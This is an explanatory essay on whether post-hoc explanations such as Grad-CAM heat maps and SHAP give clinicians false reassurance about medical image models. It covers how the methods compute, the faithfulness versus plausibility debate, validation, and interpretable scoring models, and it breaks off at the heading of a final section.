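# The argument that post-hoc explanations give false reassurance in clinical care

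## Medical image models and the explanations attached to them

Medical AI models read images or patient records and return a prediction, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Many of these models are too large for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers often attach a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. In imaging, this is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the parts the procedure rates as most influential. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) states that clinical use of medical AI is still at an early stage but has grown exponentially since 2018.

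Critics argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot justify a decision about one patient, and that it falsely reassures clinicians, who read their own assumptions into it. Defenders reply that an inexact explanation can still help a clinician catch an error or a developer find a faulty model, and that it supports accountability. Much of the disagreement depends on what the explanations compute.

### From an X-ray to a yes or no

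A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and an image classifier turns that grid into one number per disease. The classifier is often a convolutional neural network, which processes the image in layers. Small filters slide across the image, and at each position the network records how strongly the local pattern matches the filter. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative response with zero. The resulting grid is called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps from the layer before. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network trained on photographs and found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, and the fifth to whole dogs and keyboards.

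The filters come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time so that its outputs come closer to the labels on a large set of images. In *CheXNet*, an early example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports. The network returned a probability of pneumonia and a heat map. On 420 test images, it scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, while four radiologists averaged 0.387.

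The basic design has changed little since. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a similar network on the same collection. The network takes an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels, and its final convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each a coarse grid of 10 by 10 cells. It averages each map to a single number, multiplies the averages by learned weights, and adds the results and a constant to get the class score for one finding. It computes 14 such scores and converts each to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score).

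The developer turns the model's score for each finding into a yes or no by picking a threshold, and the system flags the finding when the score exceeds it. Chapagai and colleagues picked the thresholds that maximised F1 on images they had held back from training. Model confidence is the distance between the score and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, patients with scores of 0.21 and 0.95 get the same flag, but on the log-odds scale that Chapagai and colleagues use, the first score is 0.06 above the threshold and the second is 4.33 above it.

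Nothing in this procedure favours medical features over others. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a network that was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine. Staff tend to bring portable machines to patients too ill to move, so the word may well predict illness. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease, is called a shortcut. Shortcuts raise accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data but can fail at other hospitals. This is the reason for external validation, which tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

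### Black boxes and interpretable models

Anyone who has the model file can print every filter and weight, but this does not help them understand the model. As Hatherley and colleagues point out, a doctor who examined a diagnostic model this way would face millions of weighted parameters, and the output depends on all of them together. No filter has a label such as "fluid at the base of the left lung". It is just as hard to trace how the training images produced the final numbers, because tiny changes in the training data, even in their order, can alter the result. Such a model is usually called a black box. Rudin also applies the term to a model whose owner keeps it secret. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, but it would not make a deep network understandable.

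An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. Medicine has long used such models in the form of scoring systems. Hanselle, Heid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the type: check a set of features, add points for each one that is present, compare the total with a threshold. One example is the 2HELPS2B score, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Here is the whole model, as Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, set it out:

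| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity that may be seizure-like | 2 |
| Any of three repeating patterns (one-sided periodic discharges, independent periodic discharges on both sides, one-sided slow rhythmic waves) | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
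| History of seizures | 1 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, a total of 1 means about 12%, and a total of 2 or more means above 25%. A patient with past seizures and isolated spikes scores 2. A neurologist who suspects that the spikes are only electrical noise can subtract that point and see the estimate fall to about 12%, without needing a second program to explain the score.

This transparency does not extend to reading the recording, because someone with a trained eye must find the spikes before the score can be calculated. A chest X-ray consists only of pixels, with no ready-made list of features. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but holds that designers can build some forms of it into an image model without losing accuracy.

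A post-hoc explanation adds a second algorithm to a black-box model without changing the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, note the irony of addressing a complexity problem with another complex layer. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make the second algorithm part of their definition of an explanation. They write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," but a complex model has to be explained with a simpler one that approximates it.

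### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Early saliency maps worked directly on the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image, meaning how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, moves the calculation to the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there respond to larger structures than single edges, and they still preserve where in the image each structure lies. The computation runs as follows:

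1. Run the X-ray through the network. Keep the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and the class score for the disease.
2. For every cell of every feature map, compute the gradient of the class score: how much the score would rise if that cell's value rose a little.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of a map. The average is that map's weight, aₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
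5. Set negative values to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it in.

In one line, map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ). A toy network with three feature maps of two cells by two shows what the formula keeps and what it drops. (A slash separates the top row from the bottom row.)

| | Feature map | Weight | Weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 |
| A₂ | 0, 0 / 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 0 / 0, 2 |
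| A₃ | 0, 3 / 0, 0 | −1 | 0, −3 / 0, 0 |
| Sum | | | 2, −3 / 0, 2 |
| After ReLU | | | **2, 0 / 0, 2** |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are equally bright, but different filters produced them by responding to different patterns in the X-ray. One cell combines a strong response with a small weight, and the other a weaker response with a large weight. The map doesn't show this difference. The top-right cell held the largest number in the grid, 3 points of evidence *against* the disease, but it now looks the same as the bottom-left cell, where there was no response.

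How much the missing cell matters depends on the score. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network that averages each feature map and adds the averages up with weights. In a network like this, the grid before ReLU sums exactly to the class score minus its constant. The team describes the full map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. If the toy network has this design and a constant of zero, the score is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the output is 0.73. A second patient whose X-ray has no counter-evidence, so that A₃ is blank, gets the same heat map, but the score is 4 and the output is 0.98.

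Selvaraju and colleagues deleted the negative cells because they wanted only the features that raise the score, they expected negative cells to belong to other categories in the image, and their maps located objects less well without ReLU. This is sensible for a photograph of a dog next to a cat, but less so for a chest X-ray, where a radiologist may want to weigh whatever lowered the pneumonia score.

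The maps are also coarse. On a 10-by-10 grid over a 320-pixel image, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid to fit the image gives the coloured patch smooth edges but does not locate the evidence more precisely.

### Four other methods

Grad-CAM is the most common explanation method in tests with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging models. Grad-CAM appeared in 20 studies, SHAP in 9, LIME and integrated gradients in 6 each, and occlusion in 2.

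**Occlusion** covers part of the image and measures how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the network predicted "tennis ball".

**LIME** divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of patches and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its importance score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME as a method for any classifier, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

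SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orderings. These averages add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

**Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and moves in small steps to the real image, accumulating the gradient for each pixel. The resulting pixel values sum to the difference between the model's scores for the two images. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a plain gradient can be zero at the real image if the score has already levelled off, even when a feature has changed the output a great deal.

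All four methods require a choice about how to represent a missing piece of the image. A network may respond to a grey or black patch itself. Air also looks black on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline is hardly neutral.

Good mathematics doesn't settle which explanation is right either. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the first input, while the averaging rule behind SHAP credits half to each. Both methods satisfy respectable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

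### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

A heat map over one patient's X-ray is a local explanation, which concerns a single prediction. A partial dependence plot, which shows how predictions change on average as one feature changes, is a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour over many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that understanding a model in one of these ways does not imply understanding it in the other, since a feature that matters across the whole population may be irrelevant to a particular patient, and vice versa. They also distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. A clinician makes the first decision, and a hospital's purchasing committee makes the second.

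An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually drove the model's output, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to a human expert. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) illustrates plausibility with a pneumonia heat map that highlights the areas of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease.

A network might flag pneumonia because of a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. A map that highlights the marker is implausible but faithful, and it is very useful because it exposes the shortcut. If it instead highlights the lower lung, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the fault from the only person in a position to notice it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the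 worst case.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. A radiologist draws a box around the lesion, and a program computes how much the map overlaps it. Researchers have had to devise indirect tests of faithfulness because nobody knows independently what the network relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation method.

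Clinical users want explanations that are both faithful and plausible. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) requires faithfulness so that users can understand accurately how the model works, and plausibility so that they can verify its decisions and spot likely errors. But checking a decision by how plausible its explanation map looks is hard to defend if the map is not faithful to the model.

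### Trust, catching errors, accountability

Advocates of explanation in medicine promise three things, usually starting with trust. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who do not trust a model will not use it, and Martens and colleagues put acceptance and adoption first in their list of purposes. More trust is an improvement only where the model deserves it, so Selvaraju and colleagues set out to help users establish "appropriate trust". The corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A clinician can report high trust in a system and still fail to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

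The most concrete promise of explanations is that they help people catch errors. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu, with an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and accept or reject the prediction. Similarly, if the explanation for a flagged X-ray highlights the hospital's marker, the doctor would have grounds to ignore the flag. Developers can run the same check over many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. This flaw is very hard to see in the raw predictions but easy to see once an explanation lists the ID number among the influential features.

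For a heat map to help a clinician judge a prediction about one patient, it must accurately reflect how the model made that prediction. Maps for wrong predictions must also look different from maps for right ones, and the clinician must read them with an open mind. A clinician who already suspects pneumonia may take a vague highlight over the lung as support because of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favoring what one already believes.

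Accountability concerns what a clinician or a hospital can later tell a patient, an auditor or a court. Ud Din and colleagues describe accountability, transparency and trust as essential in high-stakes medical settings, and some lawmakers now demand transparency. Hatherley and colleagues explain the underlying worry that a clinician who cannot understand how a system reached its classification seems to have no justification for accepting it, and no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. A post-hoc explanation appears to provide that justification.

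A heat map may explain something other than the diagnosis. Martens and colleagues distinguish between why a system denied a loan applicant credit and why the applicant is not creditworthy. In medicine, the corresponding questions are why the model flagged an X-ray and why anyone should believe the patient has pneumonia. Even a perfectly faithful heat map only partly answers the first question and doesn't answer the second, which is usually the one the patient is asking.

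## The case that explanations give clinicians false reassurance

Reviews of medical AI still promise a lot from post-hoc explanations. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory medicine* (2026), for example, says that SHAP and LIME turn a model from an "opaque oracle" into a "verifiable diagnostic partner". Critics answer that looking at an explanation verifies very little but leaves clinicians feeling that they have checked. Their argument combines five claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

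### The explanation only approximates the model

Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would be the black box itself. If people could follow it, the original model would have needed no explanation. An explanation simple enough to follow must therefore differ from the black box somewhere.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that explanations of black-box predictions give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing the model better. The explaining algorithm learns from the black box's outputs, not from the original patient data, and it often fits those outputs only near the case in question. The rationale it gives may therefore not be the actual reason for the prediction.

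The explanation could differ from the model only in rare, harmless cases, so the argument needs another step. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. This does not quite follow, because software can detect when the simple model and the black box give different outputs for a patient, and can then withhold the explanation.

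An explanation that gets the output right for the wrong reason is much harder to detect. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a score that never used race could have produced the same pattern. Something similar could happen with X-rays if a network relies on the word "portable" and patients whose X-rays come from portable machines also tend to have hazy lower lungs. The rule "haze in the lower lung" would reproduce most of the network's flags, even though the network was responding to the word.

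Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for. They also doubt that explanations help investigators after a mistake. An imperfect rationale may lead investigators to look in the wrong place, and when a system has several black-box components, they must combine several partial explanations.

Rudin's argument works better against LIME, which fits a separate simple model, than against Grad-CAM, which builds its heat map from the network's own feature maps. Critics have a better objection to heat maps.

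### A map shows where, not what or why

Many things can occupy the same place in an image, and a saliency map does not identify which of them the network responded to. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and five colleagues, points out that these maps highlight the pixels behind a prediction without explaining how the model used them.

Rudin illustrates this with a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the first is no better a reason to believe the picture shows a husky than the second is to believe it shows a flute. Rudin argues that this happens because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture has the same edges whatever the label. A clinician who sees only the pneumonia map for an X-ray cannot know whether the maps for heart failure or a tumour would look any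 different.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but largely accept this objection for images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the viewer recognises the kidney, but nobody knows whether the network detected it or responded to something spurious in the same place. The objection is much weaker for patient records, where each input already has a meaning. An explanation that picks out a patient's body mass index and glucose level may give a doctor enough to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

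Developers sometimes overlook the limits of explanations in their own work. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases and concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from "medically relevant features rather than spurious correlations". It then concedes that Grad-CAM is too coarse to distinguish benign from malignant nodules, the distinction that matters most to the patient.

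### Explaining an output does not show that it is true

Critics would object that even a perfectly faithful heat map, with a caption naming the exact pattern the network used, would not show that the patient has the disease. Hatherley and colleagues trace this objection to Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) and to *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgment, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgment is a good one. To get from the explanation to a justification, the doctor needs a further premise, that the pattern is a reliable sign of the disease in patients like this one. The explanation does not contain that premise,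 which has to come from medical knowledge or from tests of the model.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated patients for whom they had set every cause of kidney disease. High blood pressure, age and diabetes caused the disease directly, and smoking caused it by raising blood pressure. Insulin had no effect on the disease, but people with diabetes took it. The team trained a model on 20,000 of these patients, all in hospital, using their smoking status, blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions but not their diabetes diagnoses. The model predicted well on 100,000 new patients, with an 80% chance of ranking a random patient with kidney disease above a random patient without it.

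The team then ran SHAP on the model. Insulin had the strongest association with kidney disease, smoking mattered least, and higher age lowered the predicted risk. These results described the data accurately. Insulin stood in for the missing diabetes diagnosis, and blood pressure already carried most of the information in smoking. Older people in the simulated hospital had many other reasons to be there, so kidney disease was less common among them than among younger patients. But the results would be dangerous as medical advice, because a doctor who took patients off insulin to protect their kidneys would probably make them sicker.

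The result for age is also a problem for catching errors by reading explanations. A doctor who saw that the model treated old age as protective might well dismiss its prediction, even though the model works in that hospital. Neither an odd explanation nor a sensible one proves whether a prediction is right.

### The clinician supplies the missing reason

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes an "interpretability gap" between the area that a heat map highlights and whatever made that area important to the model. The map doesn't show the reason, so the clinician has to infer it. Because of confirmation bias, the clinician will probably assume the model relied on the same features a clinician would. Cinà and colleagues attribute a similar worry to Ghassemi and colleagues, who hold that users often cannot decide whether an explanation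 makes sense for an individual case and fall back on an unwarranted intuition.

Take a 70-year-old man who comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. His doctor suspects pneumonia. The model flags his X-ray for pneumonia, and Grad-CAM puts a red patch over the lower right lung. The network could have responded to any of these things there:

| Possible source of the signal | What it would mean for the diagnosis |
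|---|---|
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid and cells) | The sign the doctor is looking for, though other diseases also cause it |
| Fluid that has leaked into the lung because of heart failure | A different disease that needs different treatment |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | Common in bedridden patients, with or without an infection |
| Fluid between the lung and the chest wall | Can accompany pneumonia but has many other causes |
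| A tube or a monitoring wire | The patient is receiving care, which is no evidence of pneumonia |
| A skin fold or a shadow from soft tissue | Nothing |
| Contrast or noise typical of a portable machine | A shortcut: the patient may have been too ill to move |

The same red patch is compatible with every row, but the doctor already favours the first because of the fever and cough. The doctor looks under the patch, finds some haze and concludes that the model has detected consolidation. This may be true, but the doctor supplied that reason and now counts it twice, as their own reading of the film and as what looks like an independent second opinion.

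A colleague who suspects heart failure could look at the same map and conclude that the model has misclassified leaked fluid as an infection. The map is equally consistent with both diagnoses, so it cannot settle the disagreement, yet it can leave each doctor more confident.

Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, warn that people tend to interpret explanations favourably even when the AI is inaccurate. Some clinicians see confirmation as a benefit. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024), the 20 participants who gave Grad-CAM at least three points out of five for usefulness found the maps helpful for purposes that included "confirming medical suspicions". Six others gave lower scores and raised concerns that included cognitive bias. Developers also supply their own interpretations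 of the maps. *A hybrid dense convolutional network and fuzzy inference system for pneumonia diagnosis* (2025) reports Grad-CAM activity in the lower and central lungs and interprets it as suggesting that the model has learned to focus on consolidation, the first row of the table.

### More confidence without more knowledge

An uninformative map should leave a doctor's confidence unchanged. Suppose half of all patients like this man have pneumonia, and the model flags 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Out of 100 such patients, it flags 40 with pneumonia and 10 without, so a flagged patient has an 80% chance of having the disease. Now suppose the red patch falls on the lower lung in 70% of both correct and false flags. Of the flagged patients with a patch there, 28 have pneumonia and 7 don't, so the chance is still 80%.

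A doctor who believes that such a patch is three times as likely with a correct flag as with a false one would raise their confidence from 80% to 92%, with no basis for the extra 12 points. These figures are invented. The argument weakens the more real maps differ between correct and false flags, and only measurement can show how much they do.

Babic and colleagues expect this kind of overconfidence because people readily turn fragments of information into a story. They point to medicine's long record of reversals, in which doctors learned that an established practice had never worked or did more harm than good. Simple rationales can make users too confident, especially if they reason poorly about probabilities or defer too much to machines. More recent reviews repeat the warning. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes an "illusion of interpretability",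 which is a particular risk when the map agrees with clinical intuition. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) cautions that clinicians may accept a wrong classification because it comes with an appealing graphic. These are warnings rather than measurements, and experiments with clinicians have produced mixed results.

Developers can add to the false confidence by how they present their maps. Rudin objects to papers that show maps only for the correct label. If the maps for all labels look alike, showing only that one makes both the method and the model look good, even if the model is always wrong.

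Some recent evaluations select their cases in a related way. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians gave 100 heat maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but all the maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. The score doesn't measure how plausible the maps look when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor would need the warning. *HybridCATNet* (2026) used 300 random X-rays and found that in 92.7% of them the map covered more than 70% of the infected area that radiologists had marked. The sample is better, but the test still measures plausibility, and a network that responded to the wrong feature inside the infected area could score just as well.

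### One patient and many patients

According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues find post-hoc explanations of no use for individual cases but think they can help in the general case. Holm likewise says that Ghassemi and colleagues value these explanations for developing fair and reliable systems, and quotes their view that explanations at the individual level "are often confusing or even misleading". Babic and colleagues make a similar exception for researchers, who can use many different approximations of a model to generate hypotheses and then test them.

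The distinction between developers and doctors is justified because developers can test their guesses about the model. A developer with a thousand maps may notice that many highlight a marker on the film, and can then cover the marker, rerun the model and see whether the scores fall. A doctor with one patient and one map has a guess and usually no way to test it.

But a single map is sometimes informative. Zech, who led the work on the "portable" shortcut, examines a heat map for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* The map gives high values to the word PORTABLE and to the letter that technicians place on the film to mark the patient's left side. No clinician could give a medical reason for that. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (2023) concludes that saliency maps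 are better suited to finding a model's incorrect points of focus than to explaining its decisions. Even Rudin grants that an explainable model would have revealed the "portable" problem.

A complete ban on explanations for individual patients therefore looks too broad. When a heat map highlights a printed word on the image, clinicians have a good reason to distrust the model's flag. A highlighted lung is a weaker reason to trust the flag, so the critics' case is strongest against using these maps as reassurance.

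### Validation without explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues would justify using a black box by testing it thoroughly. Holm quotes their call for rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible, to show that patients do better and that the system does not disproportionately affect marginalised groups. Under what Holm calls the Validation View, a clinician may rely on a system that has passed the tests used for drugs and devices, with or without an explanation.

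The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the comparison with drugs in 2019. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and that after half a century of using lithium, nobody is certain why it stabilises mood. Surgeons, by contrast, long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London argues that when medical theories are this unreliable, evidence that something works is worth more than an account of why it works. A doctor's own judgment also depends on associations that nobody else can inspect. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that benefits to patients will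 offset the loss of accuracy.

London argues that to show a system is accurate, developers should validate it for a specific task on several datasets, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it after hospitals adopt it. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a credence good, something people use because they trust someone else's knowledge of it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that regulators approved it and that other experts scrutinise it.

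Validation measures a model's accuracy across a group. If 80% of its flags are correct, that figure applies equally to every flagged patient, and the doctor still doesn't know which 20% are wrong. Critics can reply that a heat map over the lung doesn't identify them either. The objection that models often perform worse at other hospitals is harder to answer. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, but Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when the X-ray equipment changes. Ueda and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that performed significantly better on new data from the institution that supplied its training data than on data from other hospitals. Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided anyway, since medicine also uses radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because their failures need to be controlled.

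### Interpretable models

Rudin would rather use models that need no separate explanation. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, named features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately. In medicine, Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine-learning algorithms and as easy to interpret as a conventional clinical score. One reason to expect such models, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, is that a dataset may allow a huge number of different models of about equal accuracy, and developers can look for an interpretable one among them.

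Simplicity can also raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, which exposed false assumptions and errors in the data, and then reprocessing the data.

An interpretable model also makes it easier for a doctor to combine its estimate with outside information. Suppose the doctor knows that the man with the cough choked on his food yesterday, which makes pneumonia more likely. If the model is a short scoring rule, the doctor can see whether the score already includes this. Rudin argues that it is very difficult to work out how much such information should change a black box's estimate.

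### Where the critics disagree

The critics disagree about what to do when the interpretable model is less accurate. London would take the more accurate model. Babic and colleagues would decide by the task. They would accept a black box that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat, because accuracy matters most there. If a hospital uses predictions to ration dialysis machines, they want an interpretable model, because patients are owed a fair procedure with known rules. Rudin doubts that the choice comes up often, and reported that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote compares post-hoc explanation, validation and interpretable design, and considers interpretable design the most promising.

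Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard attack London's argument at the step from accuracy to benefit. Patients benefit from a model only through what clinicians do with it, and people are more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm they find opaque. Suppose doctors are right in 80 out of 100 cases on their own, a black box in 90 and an interpretable model in 86. If the doctors follow the black box in a random half of the cases, they will be right in about 85. If they always follow the interpretable model, they will be right in 86. With slightly different numbers the black box wins, so the dispute turns on how clinicians actually behave. (Hatherley, who in this paper lists the limits of post-hoc explanations, later co-wrote the 2026 defence of them.)

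Researchers also disagree about whether interpretable models prevent false reassurance. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London argues that the network had correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who needs care. An interpretable model may make this mistake more likely, because people may take its associations for causes.

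Carriero and colleagues support London on this point, since they say their conclusions also apply to fully transparent models. A short scoring rule built from their kidney data would most likely have given points for insulin too, and any doctor could have seen that in the rule.

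## The case for keeping post-hoc explanations

Defenders accept much of the critics' case. Hatherley and colleagues agree that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and can lead clinicians to rely on it too much. But they argue that the explanations can still be useful, and they reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. Following the philosopher Maya Krishnan, they separate at least three ethical problems: whether a clinician is justified in accepting an output, whether anyone can detect discrimination behind it, and how to settle a disagreement between the clinician and the system. A tool that helps with one of these problems may be worth having even if it doesn't help with the others.

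Cinà and colleagues reviewed seven criticisms and found none of them decisive. They argue that noise and deliberate manipulation can distort explanations, but that every technology can fail, and people who know how it fails can still use it. They still advise developers to use a simple, transparent model whenever possible, so they disagree with Rudin mostly about what to do when no such model is good enough.

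### Doctors' own reasons are inexact

A radiologist may explain a pneumonia diagnosis by pointing to haze in the lower right lung, but may have made the judgement from a quick overall impression and picked out the haze afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues argue that experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, yet we confidently rely on them. They cite Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, 2018), who suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Human explanations are also often biased and encourage overconfidence, so Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard on these points.

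This is a good answer to anyone who would reject an explanation merely for being inexact, since the radiologist's explanation would fail the same test. But a colleague can ask the radiologist whether it would still look like pneumonia if the patient had no fever, or whether it could be fluid from heart failure. The replies may expose a weak reason or bring out a better one. The 70-year-old man's doctor can't question the heat map in this way, because it shows the same red patch whatever the doctor asks.

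A note in Hatherley and colleagues' own paper, drawing on work by Babic and Cohen, shows why this matters. A manager turns down an upgrade, citing a real lack of money, but actually refuses for fear of losing influence. The lack of money is a good justification for the decision but a poor guide to what the manager will do next, because the answer would still be no if the money turned up. Similarly, a heat map might highlight a hazy lung when the model had responded to a monitoring wire lying across it. The haze may justify the diagnosis, but the doctor could not tell from the heat map that the model will also flag the next patient, who has a wire and clear lungs.

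Defenders can reply that people can question the model even if they can't question a heat map. A doctor could cover the wire, run the model again and see whether the score falls. Cinà and colleagues point to research on interactive explanations, including a system that lets users ask about a model in ordinary conversation. This supports the comparison with human experts where the answers come from the model's behaviour, but it is an argument for interactive tools, not static heat maps. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also cautions that explanations in natural language can sound plausible without being true.

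Another weakness of the comparison concerns why people rely on doctors. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, borrow an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients who sign a consent form before surgery trust the surgeon because of years of training, certification and oversight by other doctors, not because of the form. Without that trust, the form would not reassure them. If experts' explanations work the same way, we rely on experts despite their inexact reasons, which would make inexact explanations tolerable but wouldn't show that they help.

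The comparison with human decisions can also support having no explanation at all. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the objection that demanding explainability of AI is ad hoc when human medical decisions are often opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reject equal standards for humans and algorithms and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher one. Cinà and colleagues also want more oversight of AI than of other healthcare interventions, partly because it can spread so quickly. A faulty model makes the same mistake at every hospital that uses it, so it can affect more patients than one radiologist with a bad habit.

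### Useful falsehoods

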